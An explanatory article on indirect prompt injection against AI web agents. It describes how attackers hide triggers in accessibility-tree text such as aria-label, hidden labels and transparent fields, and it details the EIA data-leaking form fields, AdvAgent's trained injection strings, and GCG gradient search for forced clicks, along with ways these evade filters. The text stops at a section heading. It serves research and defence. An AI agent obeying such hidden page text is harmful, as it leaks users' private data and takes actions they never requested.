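# Hidden triggers for web agents: attacks through the accessibility tree and rendered pixels, and why content filters miss them

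## What does a web agent see when it opens a page?

A web agent is an AI system in which a language model operates a browser for a user. The user types a request, such as finding the cheapest train to Ghent on Friday, and the model chooses the clicks, typing and scrolling to carry it out. The software around the model gives it each page as text, a screenshot or both. The text is usually the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers build for screen readers (programs that read pages aloud to blind people).

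Web pages contain a lot of material that neither the user nor the agent's developer wrote, and some of it may come from an attacker. Anyone who can write into a page can place a trigger in it. A trigger is a piece of text or a pattern of pixels that makes the model choose a particular action, called the target action, but that a person looking at the page doesn't notice. Researchers can compute triggers automatically. How a trigger works depends on what the software gives the model and in what form.

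### The agent loop

Web agents work in rounds. Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, describe the cycle for BrowserGym, an open-source framework that they ran with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta:

1. BrowserGym loads the page and extracts its accessibility tree.
2. It assembles a prompt from some general context, the user's goal, the tree and a description of the available actions, with the syntax that each action must follow.
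3. The model answers in text.
4. BrowserGym picks the action out of the answer, for example `click('142')`, and converts it into a Python function call.
5. The function acts on the browser, the page changes, and the cycle starts again with the changed page.

The fourth step matters a lot to an attacker. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop for agents that work from screenshots. There the model often gives a short explanation along with the action it recommends, and the agent's software discards the explanation and keeps only the command. The command identifies a page element by number, and that number can refer to a different element after a reload if the products appear in a different order. To succeed, an attacker therefore has to make the model produce a command that the software can extract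 and that points to the element the attacker intended.

### From HTML to tree and screenshot

A page starts as HTML, the marked-up text that a web server sends. The browser parses it into the Document Object Model (DOM), its internal tree of all the elements in the page. Parsing removes almost nothing. Scripts can keep adding, removing and rewriting elements after the page has loaded, and software that reads only the original HTML would miss these changes.

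Developers can include a page's HTML in the model's input, as *BeSafe-Bench*, a safety benchmark for agents, does. But *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) leaves out full HTML because HTML uses far more tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) than a tree or a screenshot and quickly fills the context of many models. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single form field for a weight in kilograms took up more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the accessibility tree.

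The browser builds that tree from the DOM, keeping what matters to someone who cannot see the page. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) describes the result as a subset of the DOM. Each node has a role (button, link, heading), a name (usually the label a person would read) and, where it applies, a state, such as whether a box is ticked. The agent's software adds a number so that the model can refer to the node. According to *Region4Web* (2026), BrowserGym requests the tree from Chrome, drops the nodes without accessible content and writes each remaining one as an indented line with its identifier, role, name and value.

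The accessibility tree leaves out colours and most of the layout. It represents a picture by its name, which may be empty if the page's author wrote no description; *Region4Web* then uses the address of the image file instead. BrowserGym also removes wrapper elements that have no properties, so the elements they grouped become a flat list. The tree's quality also depends on the site's markup. Google's *Build agent-friendly websites*, a guide for web developers, describes a plain container element that styling and script have turned into a working button, with nothing in the DOM to mark it as one. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the documentation for software that lets Claude models operate a browser, lists interfaces drawn on a canvas, embedded video and elements inside frames from other sites as further gaps.

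The browser makes the screenshot from the DOM rather than from the accessibility tree, by applying the style sheets, computing the layout and painting the pixels. The tree and the screenshot therefore leave out different parts of the same DOM. The screenshot keeps layout, colour and photographs but omits element roles and link addresses. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) builds a family of test attacks on this gap, using innocent-looking buttons whose destinations appear only in the HTML. The tree can contain text that the browser never paints, such as image descriptions, and attackers have several other ways of getting unseen text into it.

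### One page in three forms

Take a page from an imaginary plant shop. A person sees the heading "Potted fern", a photograph of the plant, a price and a blue button that reads "Add to basket". The HTML might be this:

```
<h1>Potted fern</h1>
<div class="card">
  <img src="fern-01.jpg" alt="Fern in a clay pot">
  <div class="price-row"><span>12 euros</span></div>
  <button class="blue">Add to basket</button>
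</div>
```

*TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, prints one wiki page as HTML, as a tree and as a screenshot. In roughly its notation, the tree for the plant shop would be:

```
[1] heading 'Potted fern', visible
[2] image 'Fern in a clay pot', visible
    StaticText '12 euros'
[3] button 'Add to basket', clickable, visible
```

The accessibility tree leaves out both wrappers, the colour of the button and the name of the image file. It includes the words "Fern in a clay pot", although the person at the screen sees only the photograph.

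Suppose the screenshot shows a browser window of 1024 by 768 pixels. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) typically cuts the image into square patches and converts each one into a list of numbers, which it processes alongside the text. Patch sizes differ between models, but with 32-pixel squares, the window yields 32 × 24 = 768 patches. A photograph of 320 by 320 pixels fills 100 of them if it lines up with the grid, while a button of 160 by 48 pixels touches about a dozen. At three colour values per pixel, the photograph contains 307,200 numbers, compared with five words in the tree. Whoever supplies the photograph chooses nearly all of those numbers, though colour conversion and resizing can change them later.

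Now the user asks for the fern. An agent with the tree can answer `click('3')`, but an agent with only the screenshot has to give a position. In Google's guide to computer use with Gemini models, the model gives positions on a 1000 by 1000 grid, whatever the size of the window, and the developer's code converts them to pixels. If the centre of the button is at pixel (256, 576) in a 1024 by 768 window, the model should answer (250, 750). The code then computes 250/1000 × 1024 = 256 and 750/1000 × 768 = 576, and clicks there. The shop shows a basket with one item, and the software captures the new page for the next round.

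### Screenshots alone, or a list of elements as well

Zhang and colleagues distinguish computer-use agents from browser-use agents. Computer-use agents receive only a screenshot and click at coordinates. Browser-use agents also receive a numbered list of interactive elements, each with a role and a label, and click by number. Research on text attacks often uses agents that receive the accessibility tree but no screenshot, as Johnson and colleagues did.

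Some agents get a list of elements along with a screenshot, while others get only the screenshot. *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark on Salesforce's business software, gave its browser agents a screenshot with marks drawn over the elements, plus a numbered text list. Its computer-use agents got a plain screenshot of the desktop. *OS-Omni* (2026), which tests agents on desktops, phones and the web, uses only screenshots in its main experiments because not every application exposes clean structured data.

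In 2026 the large vendors offer both text-based and screenshot-based tools for web agents. Anthropic's browser tool supplies the accessibility tree and screenshots, and the company advises reading the tree first because on a typical page that often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot. Its separate computer use tool uses only screenshots and coordinates. In a developer guide that covers its GPT-6 models, OpenAI offers a choice between screenshots with mouse and keyboard control and a toolset that returns page text with a list of elements. For GPT-6 Astra, it instead recommends having the model write short programs that operate the interface and return screenshots or text. Google's Gemini tool relies on screenshots, but the company's guide for web developers describes modern agents as combining the DOM and the accessibility tree with a visual rendering.

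It is harder to tell which inputs finished consumer products use. When OpenAI launched its browser ChatGPT Atlas in October 2025, the software developer Simon Willison quoted its advice to site owners, which said that Atlas interprets pages using the labels and roles that support screen readers. That may have changed since. Such products have also become more independent. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the extension now comes with every paid Claude plan and can act without approval for each step, after a classifier has checked the action. An agent built specifically for the browser probably receives both the accessibility tree and the pixels, at least some of the time, and an attacker can use whichever is easier to reach.

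According to Anthropic's documentation, the page-reading function should return every visible element by default. But the developer's application extracts the elements, so the developer's code determines what counts as visible.

### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places input in outside content, such as a web page, so that a model reading it acts for the attacker. It is called indirect because the input reaches the model through that content, rather than from a user who types manipulative text into the chat. The user is the victim of an indirect injection and may never have seen the input.

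The attack works because the user's request and the page reach the model together. Google (2026) writes in its security guidance for developers of browser agents that language models treat instructions and data as "a single sequence of tokens". BrowserGym's prompt includes both the goal and the tree as text. With a screenshot, the numbers for the patches join the same sequence. The model computes the probability of its next word from the whole sequence, and no fixed rule lets only the user's part count as a command. Developers can label the page's part as untrusted, and they train models to give the user's wishes priority, but these measures only shift the probabilities and don't strictly separate the two parts. Google therefore considers it impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself. Anthropic warns customers that Claude sometimes follows instructions in page content even when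 they conflict with the customer's own.

A successful injection against a chatbot produces a bad answer, which somebody may still catch. A web agent's software turns the model's answer directly into an action, often in a browser where the user is already logged in to the sites involved.

The word "instruction" is a little narrow for attacks on web agents. Han and colleagues distinguish prompt injection, which depends on the model following injected instructions or cues, from their own attack, which changes the pixels of a picture and contains no instruction. In a broader sense the two belong together, because in both the attacker supplies part of the input, and that part makes the target action more likely whether or not it makes sense to a person.

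### Who can write into a page

A web page usually has several authors, even if it looks like one document, and each can get content to the agent through a different part of the page.

| Who | What they control | Where it reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner | The whole page | Tree and screenshot |
| Advertiser | The content of an advertising slot | Screenshot; also the tree if the software can read the frame |
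| Merchant | The title, description and photograph of a listing | Names and text in the tree; pixels of the photograph |
| Commenter | A comment, review or profile, sometimes with a picture | Text in the tree; text and pixels in the screenshot |
| Intruder | Whatever a break-in or a malicious browser extension opens up | Possibly everything |

The site's owner need not be a criminal. Johnson and colleagues imagine the owner of a chess site planting a trigger to stop people from using agents to play for them, and the owner of a games site planting one to send agents to the site's blog. Their example of an intruder is a malicious browser extension that inserts a trigger into login pages and collects passwords.

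Attackers who control only a small part of a page may be the greater worry for ordinary users, because they can reach them on sites that users have good reason to trust. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) lists malicious sites, third-party content in frames, and user reviews as places where injections can appear. Google's testing for Chrome prioritizes social media posts and advertisements because they reach many people at once. The design Parker describes also withholds frames from the model if their sources are unrelated to the task, so the agent may not receive everything the user sees, such as banner advertisements. Google started with a simpler version of this scheme.

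Han and colleagues study an attacker in about the weakest position of any in the table. The attacker supplies one product thumbnail or profile photograph, cannot change the page's code or add text, and does not know where on the page the picture will appear or which number the agent's software will give it.

### Access to the model, and what counts as success

An attacker needs a place on the page to put an input and a way to find an input that will work. How they find one depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can use them to compute gradients. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of the input would raise or lower the probability of a given answer, which guides the search. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's output and has to keep trying inputs and adjusting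 them based on the results.

Experiments mix these conditions. Han and colleagues give the attacker white-box access to the model and the agent's code while preparing the image, then allow only that one fixed image on the live page. They present this as a measure of the worst case. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the attacker has black-box access with up to ten rounds of queries, and knows how the defence works but not its weights or gradients. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of their leading models, so an outsider with a gradient-based method has to compute the trigger on an open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a model it was not optimised for.

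Nearly all of these studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials that succeed, but they define success differently. Johnson and colleagues count a response if it passes BrowserGym's syntax check and triggers the target function. They also report a stricter rate for responses that contain the exact target text, and the two rates can differ merely because the model wrote double quotation marks instead of single ones. Han and colleagues count only the action that the browser executes. By that standard, none of the earlier image attacks they tested averaged above 17.4%. Zhang and colleagues record three stages: whether the agent lands on the attacker's page, interacts with it, and completes the harmful act, such as submitting a password, so the same attack can have a high success rate at the first stage and a low one at the last.

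Small samples are another reason for caution. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* compared agents given only the accessibility tree with agents given the tree and a screenshot, using Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash on a calendar site. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 trials (8.7%) without the screenshot and 11 of 105 (10.5%) with it, which is not a significant difference. With so few trials, the results are about as consistent with the screenshot lowering the success rate by six percentage points as with it raising the rate by nearly ten. The agents also completed only about one in ten of their legitimate tasks, so some attacks may have failed because the agents could rarely finish any task.

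## How can text reach the agent without the user seeing it?

In the plant shop example, the words "Fern in a clay pot" reached the agent, but a sighted user would see only the photograph. Shops write these descriptions for blind customers. Anyone who can edit a description can replace it with other text, and a sighted user won't notice.

How much unseen text an agent receives depends on whether it reads HTML, the accessibility tree or only screenshots.

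### What browsers drop and what they keep

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, sets the rules for the accessibility tree. Elements are included by default, as W3C's *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree* illustrates, and only specific rules exclude them.

The strictest rule for the accessibility tree covers elements that the browser shows to nobody. A page's author can hide an element this way with the style `display:none` or `visibility:hidden`, or with the HTML attribute `hidden`, and many sites do this for closed menus and error messages that don't apply yet. W3C's *Draft re write of Section 5*, an early text of the rule, states that browsers "MUST NOT" include such elements, or anything inside them, in the tree.

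The rule for `aria-hidden` is weaker. This attribute is part of ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications), a W3C standard that adds attributes for screen readers to HTML. Setting it to "true" removes an element from the accessibility tree but leaves it on the screen, which is useful for decoration. A discussion on Bugzilla, a bug tracker for browser developers, quotes the W3C rule that browsers "SHOULD NOT" include such elements in the tree.

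Other elements mostly stay in the tree, including many that users can't see. web.dev's *Hiding and updating content* gives developers a style that moves text off the left edge of the screen, where only screen readers will find it. Text that matches its background colour and fully transparent text also stay in the tree, because the browser doesn't treat either as hidden. The `aria-label` attribute gives an element a name that never appears on screen and replaces the visible wording in the tree, so a button that reads "Add to basket" can have a completely different name there.

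Text that the first rule removes can still enter the tree through `aria-labelledby` or `aria-describedby`, which let a page author use one element's text as another element's name or description. The website HTML5 Accessibility warns that this works even when the element supplying the text is hidden, and that W3C intends it. A browser test on Searchfox, a code search site, quotes the rule that browsers "MUST include" the hidden text in such cases. So a paragraph hidden with `display:none` can appear in the tree as the name of a visible button.

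The algorithm for all this is in W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), and it is intricate enough to trouble specialists. In Igalia's *Accessible name computation in Chromium chapter III* (2023), an engineer who had worked on Chromium's implementation on and off for nearly two years reports problems in the specification itself. A developer of web agents could easily miss that `display:none` text can reach the model.

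University of Illinois' *Hiding Content Techniques* compares several of these methods by their effect on the screen and on the tree. The same comparison works for agents:

| Content | Agent reading raw HTML | Agent reading the tree | Agent reading only screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment in the source code | Yes | No | No |
| Text under `display:none`, `visibility:hidden` or `hidden` | Yes | No, unless another element takes its name or description from it | No |
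| `aria-label` or image description | Yes | Yes | No |
| Off-screen or fully transparent text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Visible text marked `aria-hidden` | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Words inside a photograph | No | No | Yes |

The first column is a worst case because agent software may filter the HTML or convert it into something shorter before the model gets it (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *LoginTrap*). The last two rows show the opposite case, where the user can see content that an agent reading only the tree can't.

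### Why browsers can't simply drop invisible text

A search button often shows only a magnifying glass. Someone who can't see the icon needs the word "Search", so the page's author has to include it as hidden text. Indiana University's *Hidden content and web page accessibility* recommends a visually hidden style for text meant only for screen readers. If browsers stopped passing this text to screen readers, many pages would break for disabled users.

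Agents would be affected too, because an agent reading the tree needs the word "Search" as much as a blind user does. *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes problems with two obvious filters. Ignoring `aria-label` attributes would deprive the agent of text that explains what a form field is for. Removing transparent elements would also remove many legitimate ones, since pages often load an element at zero opacity and fade it in. The discussion of defences covers more selective ways to remove invisible content.

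Legitimate labels often contain instructions too, which makes this kind of attack harder to prevent. For example, a form label may include an instruction to enter a phone number without spaces, and the agent should follow it. A model that ignored every instruction in the page would be worse at filling in forms.

### EIA: form fields that nobody sees

Liao and colleagues used this gap to collect private data. Their environmental injection attack (EIA) adds a fully transparent form field to a page, with a short note, worded like ordinary help text, indicating that the recipient's name, for example, goes there. If the agent types the name into the field, a script sends it to the attacker and removes the field, and the agent continues with the real form.

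The attacker has to control the page's code. Liao and colleagues imagine a dishonest developer at the site, or an honest one who builds it with a contaminated software library. The attacker doesn't know what the user has asked for, but can see which data the site's forms collect.

The researchers tried two designs. One inserts a new form, with the note either in its text or in an `aria-label`. The other copies the real field, including its style and naming, and adds the note to the copy. They placed each design at eight positions on the page, from top to bottom.

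They tested the attack on SeeAct, a web agent framework from 2024 that chooses each action in two stages:

1. The model receives the screenshot and describes the next action in words.
2. The model receives the screenshot, the description and the page's HTML elements, and picks the element that fits.

The test set consisted of 177 steps involving personal data, taken from saved copies of real websites in the Mind2Web dataset. An attack counted as successful if the agent chose the injected field and typed text at least 95% similar to the correct value.

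With OpenAI's GPT-4V as the model, the copied field succeeded in 70% of steps when it was directly above the real one. This was the highest rate of any combination, and it is the figure in the paper's abstract. The same design succeeded in 4% of steps at the bottom of the page and averaged 38% across the eight positions. Liao and colleagues suspect that the model tends to choose the first suitable field it finds.

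The attack succeeded less often against two open models, with a best rate of 49% for a LLaVA model with 72 billion parameters and 16% for one with 7 billion. Liao and colleagues conclude that more capable models are also more vulnerable. They may be right, but part of the difference comes from the definition of success, which requires the agent to type the right data into a fake form. An agent that can't fill in a real form properly will rarely do that. Without any attack, GPT-4V handled 78% of the steps correctly and the smallest model only 10%.

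The second goal was to obtain the user's full request, which reveals more than any one field. A flight booking request, for example, might include dates, route and email address. The transparent version of the attack never obtained it, because SeeAct's first stage works only from the screenshot, which looked normal. The model therefore planned to type a name or an address as usual. In the second stage it sometimes picked the attacker's field, but it typed the ordinary value there. When Liao and colleagues made the text faintly visible, the attack obtained the full request in up to 16% of steps with GPT-4V, but never with the two open models.

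Liao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary malicious script can already steal what someone types into a form, so an attacker who controls the page's code doesn't need an agent to get the recipient's name. Stealing the full request is a new risk, because the user never types it into the page, but the attack needed visible text to get it. Hidden text may matter more on sites that let outsiders write image descriptions or labels but block their scripts. Neither EIA nor the next study tests that case.

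### AdvAgent: strings learned from the agent's own reactions

Liao and colleagues wrote their notes by hand, while *AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model trained to write them. The paper first appeared as AdvWeb, and some of the same researchers also worked on EIA.

The attack changes one part of an action. The user might ask the agent to buy Microsoft shares, and the attacker wants it to type "NVIDIA" into the same box. To this end the attacker puts a sentence or two of English into an `aria-label` on the page. The attacker has only black-box access to the agent. Training the writer took four steps:

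1. GPT-4 wrote ten candidate strings for each of 240 training tasks.
2. The researchers inserted each string into its page, ran the agent and recorded whether it took the target action.
3. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to imitate the strings that had worked.
4. They trained it further on pairs of strings, one that had worked and one that had failed.

The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that developers normally use to make chatbots more helpful. It minimises this quantity, averaged over pages:

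$$-\sum_{i,j}\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(q_i^{+}\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q_i^{+}\mid h)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(q_j^{-}\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q_j^{-}\mid h)}\right)$$

Here *h* is the page, *q*⁺ is a string that worked and *q*⁻ is one that failed. The model being trained is π<sub>θ</sub>, and π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy from the end of step 3. The function σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the copy.

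At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and one pair contributes −log σ(0) = 0.69 to the loss. Suppose training doubles the probability of the string that worked and halves that of the one that failed. With β set to 1, the bracket becomes log 2 + log 2 = 1.39, and the pair's contribution falls to 0.22. The model thus learns from the difference between the two strings, which can be a single word. In one case, replacing "you" with "I" made a failed string succeed.

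Xu and colleagues tested the result on 200 further Mind2Web tasks from finance, medicine, housing and cooking, again with SeeAct. They counted an attack as successful only if the operation, the page element and the typed value all matched the attacker's choice exactly. The average ASR was 97.5% with GPT-4V and 99.8% with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. With GPT-4V, the model from step 3 alone reached 69.5%, so learning from failures added 28 percentage points.

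The paper also ran three older attacks on the same tasks. Hand-written strings reached 45.4% with GPT-4V, and strings that GPT-4 wrote without feedback from the agent reached 64.3%. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that uses a model's gradients to choose which tokens of a trigger to replace, scored zero. But the researchers computed the GCG triggers on a different, open model, so this result is weak evidence of how GCG would perform with white-box access to the agent's own model.

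Several follow-up tests started from strings that had already worked on GPT-4V:

- Swapping one target for another, such as a different company name, left the ASR at 98.5%. The attacker can reuse a string without any new training.
- Placing the string before the page element instead of after it lowered the ASR to 71.0% on average and to 26.0% on finance sites.
- Moving the string from `aria-label` to the element's `id` attribute gave 97.0%.
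- Trying 25 strings per subject area on Gemini 1.5 Flash gave 18.0%. That is 18 successes in 100 attempts, 15 of them on medical sites.

The `id` result depends on the agent's input. SeeAct received the string because it works from HTML elements. An `id` is an internal code for scripts and style sheets, and browsers don't use it as an element's name in the accessibility tree, so an agent reading only that tree should not have received the string.

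AdvAgent did surprisingly well given that EIA's second goal failed completely. Both attacked SeeAct with GPT-4V and left the screenshot's content unchanged, so SeeAct's first stage should still have planned to type "Microsoft" under AdvAgent's attack. AdvAgent may have succeeded because "NVIDIA" fits a plan to type a company name, while a user's entire request doesn't fit a plan to type an address. AdvAgent's training probably helped too. Xu and colleagues didn't compare AdvAgent with EIA, so these explanations are guesses.

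AdvAgent also gives its attacker favorable conditions. The string sits at the element the agent is about to use, so the attacker has a particular task in mind. Training needs many trial runs against the victim agent. Like EIA, AdvAgent tested single steps on saved pages, so it doesn't show how often a whole purchase would go wrong.

### Old models and later tests

The models in both studies are old. Xu and colleagues used a preview version of GPT-4V that OpenAI released in November 2023, and Gemini 1.5 Flash came out in May 2024. Developers have since trained newer models specifically to resist injections. AdvAgent's strings mostly failed when transferred between two models of the same period, so there is little reason to expect the 2024 strings to work on a model from 2026. An attacker could train new strings, but the old figures don't show how well those would work.

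*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) later tested EIA on 163 Mind2Web tasks, though as a comparison for its own image attack rather than as a fair rerun. Against SeeAct, EIA succeeded in 2.5% to 5.5% of tasks on four open models, 3.0% on GPT-5.4 and 1.8% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Against OpenClaw, an agent that chooses its action in one stage, EIA succeeded in 22.7% of tasks on one of the open models, up from 5.5% with SeeAct.

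Those rates are far below 70%, but Dai and colleagues changed the attack. They left out EIA's changes to the DOM, showed its text openly in the screenshot, and tried to make the agent click on something rather than type private data into a hidden field. The low rates suggest that a line of visible EIA-style text is weak against these agents. They don't show whether the agents would resist a hidden field.

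Newer models can still fall for false claims on a webpage. Guo and colleagues put a pop-up on copies of 80 real webpages, with the false message that the user had to log in before continuing. They controlled the whole page and hid nothing. The agents entered private data on the attacker's login page in 86% of trials on average, across GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-4o is about as old as Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the other three are newer than any model in the EIA and AdvAgent experiments, though none of the four was a leading model by October 2026.

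### Hidden from whom?

Research papers often call such attacks "stealthy", which can mean hidden from the user looking at the page, a person reading its source code or a program scanning it. An attack hidden from one of these can be obvious to another.

Xu and colleagues call an attack stealthy if the page looks exactly the same to the user with and without the string. A string in an `aria-label` meets this definition because browsers don't display that attribute. EIA comes close, but its transparent field still takes up room and leaves a strange blank space in the form if it fits badly. Liao and colleagues prepared five pages on which the field was almost impossible to spot, adjusting one by hand, and the agent leaked data on four of the five.

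Dai and colleagues asked 30 people to compare screenshots of EIA with screenshots of their own attack and pick the malicious one. They picked EIA in 58 of 60 comparisons. But the screenshots again showed the version of EIA with visible text, so the result doesn't contradict Liao and colleagues.

These definitions assume that the user can see and is watching the screen. A blind user's screen reader would read AdvAgent's `aria-label` aloud, and it would probably sound very strange. A user who hands over a task and walks away will miss even the pop-up from *LoginTrap*.

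People who read the source code can spot these attacks much more easily. AdvAgent's strings are plain English, and some tell the model to disregard its other instructions, so a developer who looked at the affected element would see at once that something was wrong. EIA's notes are less conspicuous because they resemble normal help text, but the duplicate field and the script that sends its contents elsewhere might reveal the attack. Triggers found by GCG tend to look like gibberish, so a reader would notice them but couldn't tell what they were for. Ordinary users rarely look at source code. The honest developer with a contaminated library might see the library's additions if they are somewhere developers check.

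Liao and colleagues submitted their altered pages to VirusTotal, a service that checks files and websites for malware, and it flagged none of them. They attribute this to such tools looking for harmful code, whereas EIA's instructions are harmless-looking sentences. The test doesn't show much about how a content filter built to find prompt injections would perform. Xu and colleagues didn't run a scanner, but they tried three defences that change the agent's prompt. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, AdvAgent still succeeded in 89% to 90% of trials. A filter that searches for suspicious phrases would probably catch the blunter AdvAgent strings, but it would have more trouble with EIA, whose notes use the same words as ordinary web forms.

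## How does gradient-based search find a trigger for the accessibility tree, and how well does it work?

The text attacks described so far used plain English written by people or by a language model. In gradient-based search, a program instead starts from arbitrary text, such as a row of exclamation marks, and keeps replacing pieces of it until the model outputs the target action. The search requires white-box access to a model, ideally the one that the victim's agent uses.

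### From single letters to whole answers

The method grew out of research on classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) looked for the letter in a news story whose replacement would most mislead a classifier.

Trying every letter in every position would take thousands of runs of the classifier. HotFlip estimates all the results from one run forwards and one backwards. It writes each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, where the entry for the character in the text is 1 and the rest are 0. Replacing *a* with *b* changes the entry for *a* from 1 to 0 and the entry for *b* from 0 to 1. The backward run produces the gradient, which gives the slope of the classifier's error for each entry. The slope for *b* minus the slope for *a* estimates how much the swap would change the error.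 In one example, changing a single letter in the word "mood" switched the classifier's label for a report on Soweto's centenary from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%.

HotFlip computes its changes for one text at a time. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short strings that mislead a model whatever text follows them. They averaged the gradient over a batch of texts with the same trigger in front, so a replacement scored well only if it helped across the batch. Three added words cut one classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86% to 29%. The researchers also attacked models that answer questions about a passage, and noted that somebody could do this by changing a web page. They argued that universal triggers are especially useful to attackers because anyone can copy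 one and use it without access to the model.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to jailbreaking chatbots, which means getting them to answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. Its search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), looks for a string that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing, after which it usually goes on to answer the request. On 100 harmful requests not used in the search, a single string succeeded 98% of the time with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, two small open models.

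*The Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Johnson, Pham and Le, 2025), the published version of the BrowserGym study introduced earlier, keeps the algorithm but changes the target output from a statement of agreement to a browser action.

### What the search minimises

GCG scores every trigger by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model will answer with the target action:

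$$\mathcal{L}(x_{trig})=-\log p_\theta\left(y_{targ}\mid x_{pre}\,\|\,x_{trig}\,\|\,x_{post}\right)$$

Here *y*<sub>targ</sub> is the target action, written exactly as the agent's software expects it, θ stands for the model's weights, and ‖ joins pieces of text. In BrowserGym, *x*<sub>pre</sub> contains the general context, the user's goal and the part of the tree above the trigger. The rest of the tree and the list of available actions make up *x*<sub>post</sub>. The attacker can change only *x*<sub>trig</sub>. Zou and colleagues always put their string at the end of the user's request, but an attacker on a web page can't control the text before and after the trigger.

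A loss of zero means that the model is certain to write the target action. The less likely the action, the higher the loss.

Suppose an attacker has bought an advertisement on the plant shop's page, and the agent's software has given it the number 7. The target action is `click('7')`. A model writes its answer token by token, so the probability of the whole action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the loss is a sum with one term for each. With made-up numbers and a simple division into tokens, it might look like this:

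| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| `click` | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| `('` | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| `7` | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| `')` | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The total loss is 4.77, which corresponds to a probability of just under 1%. Almost two thirds of the loss comes from the number. The model is already fairly likely to click on something, so the trigger mainly has to change what it clicks on.

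### One round of GCG

The attacker fixes the length of the trigger and fills it with arbitrary tokens. GCG then repeats the following steps:

1. It runs the model forwards to get the current loss and backwards to get the gradient at every position in the trigger.
2. For each position, it shortlists the tokens whose gradients suggest the largest drop in the loss.
3. It draws a random sample of replacements from these shortlists, each changing one token.
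4. It runs the model on each of the resulting triggers and computes the real loss.
5. It keeps the trigger with the lowest loss for the next round.

Zou and colleagues used triggers of 20 tokens and shortlisted 256 replacements for each token, which gives 5,120 options per round. They tested 512 of these in each of 500 rounds, for a total of 256,000 trials. Testing every possible replacement would have been impractical, because with a vocabulary of, say, 128,000 tokens, a 20-token trigger has about 2.56 million possible single-token replacements per round.

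AutoPrompt, an earlier method, differs from GCG mainly in the third step. It picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG samples from all positions. Zou and colleagues found that this made a large difference. When they tried to make Vicuna-7B output exact strings of harmful text, GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt for 25%, with the same number of trials per round. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 57% and 3%.

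Getting the model to output an exact string is the more relevant test for web agents, because the agent's software accepts an action only in the right syntax, while a chatbot can agree to a harmful request in many different words.

### Why GCG has to check the gradient's estimates

In this example, again with made-up numbers, the trigger is one word long and the vocabulary has five words. When the trigger is "lamp", the current choice, the model gives the target action a probability of 2%, so the loss is 3.91.

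| Word | Slope of the loss | Estimated loss | Real probability | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp (current) | 0.4 | 3.91 | 2% | 3.91 |
| fern | −1.9 | 1.61 | 1% | 4.61 |
| seven | −0.9 | 2.61 | 10% | 2.30 |
| of | 0.1 | 3.61 | 2.5% | 3.69 |
| quick | 0.7 | 4.21 | not tested | not tested |

The estimated loss is the current loss plus the slope of the new word minus the slope of "lamp". For "fern" this gives 3.91 − 1.9 − 0.4 = 1.61, or a probability of about 20%. With a shortlist of three, GCG then runs the model on "fern", "seven" and "of". "Fern" actually gives a probability of only 1%, which is worse than "lamp". "Seven" raises the probability to 10%, so GCG keeps it.

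A program that relied on the gradient alone would have chosen "fern" and ended up with a worse trigger than it started with. The estimate is wrong because a gradient describes only very small changes. It predicts that the loss will fall by 0.023 for a mixture of 99% "lamp" and 1% "fern", and that may well be accurate. But a page can't contain 1% of a word, so the program has to replace the whole word. Over a change that large, the loss can fall at first and then rise again.

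The shortlist can also leave out good words. "Quick" has the worst slope, so GCG doesn't test it, even though it might have been the best of the five.

GCG chooses a sequence of tokens, but a web page contains text, which the agent's software may split into different tokens. For instance, if the search chooses "car" and "pet" as neighbouring tokens, the model may receive the single token "carpet", which can have a very different effect. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, therefore discard every candidate whose tokens change when converted to text and back.

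### One trigger for many requests

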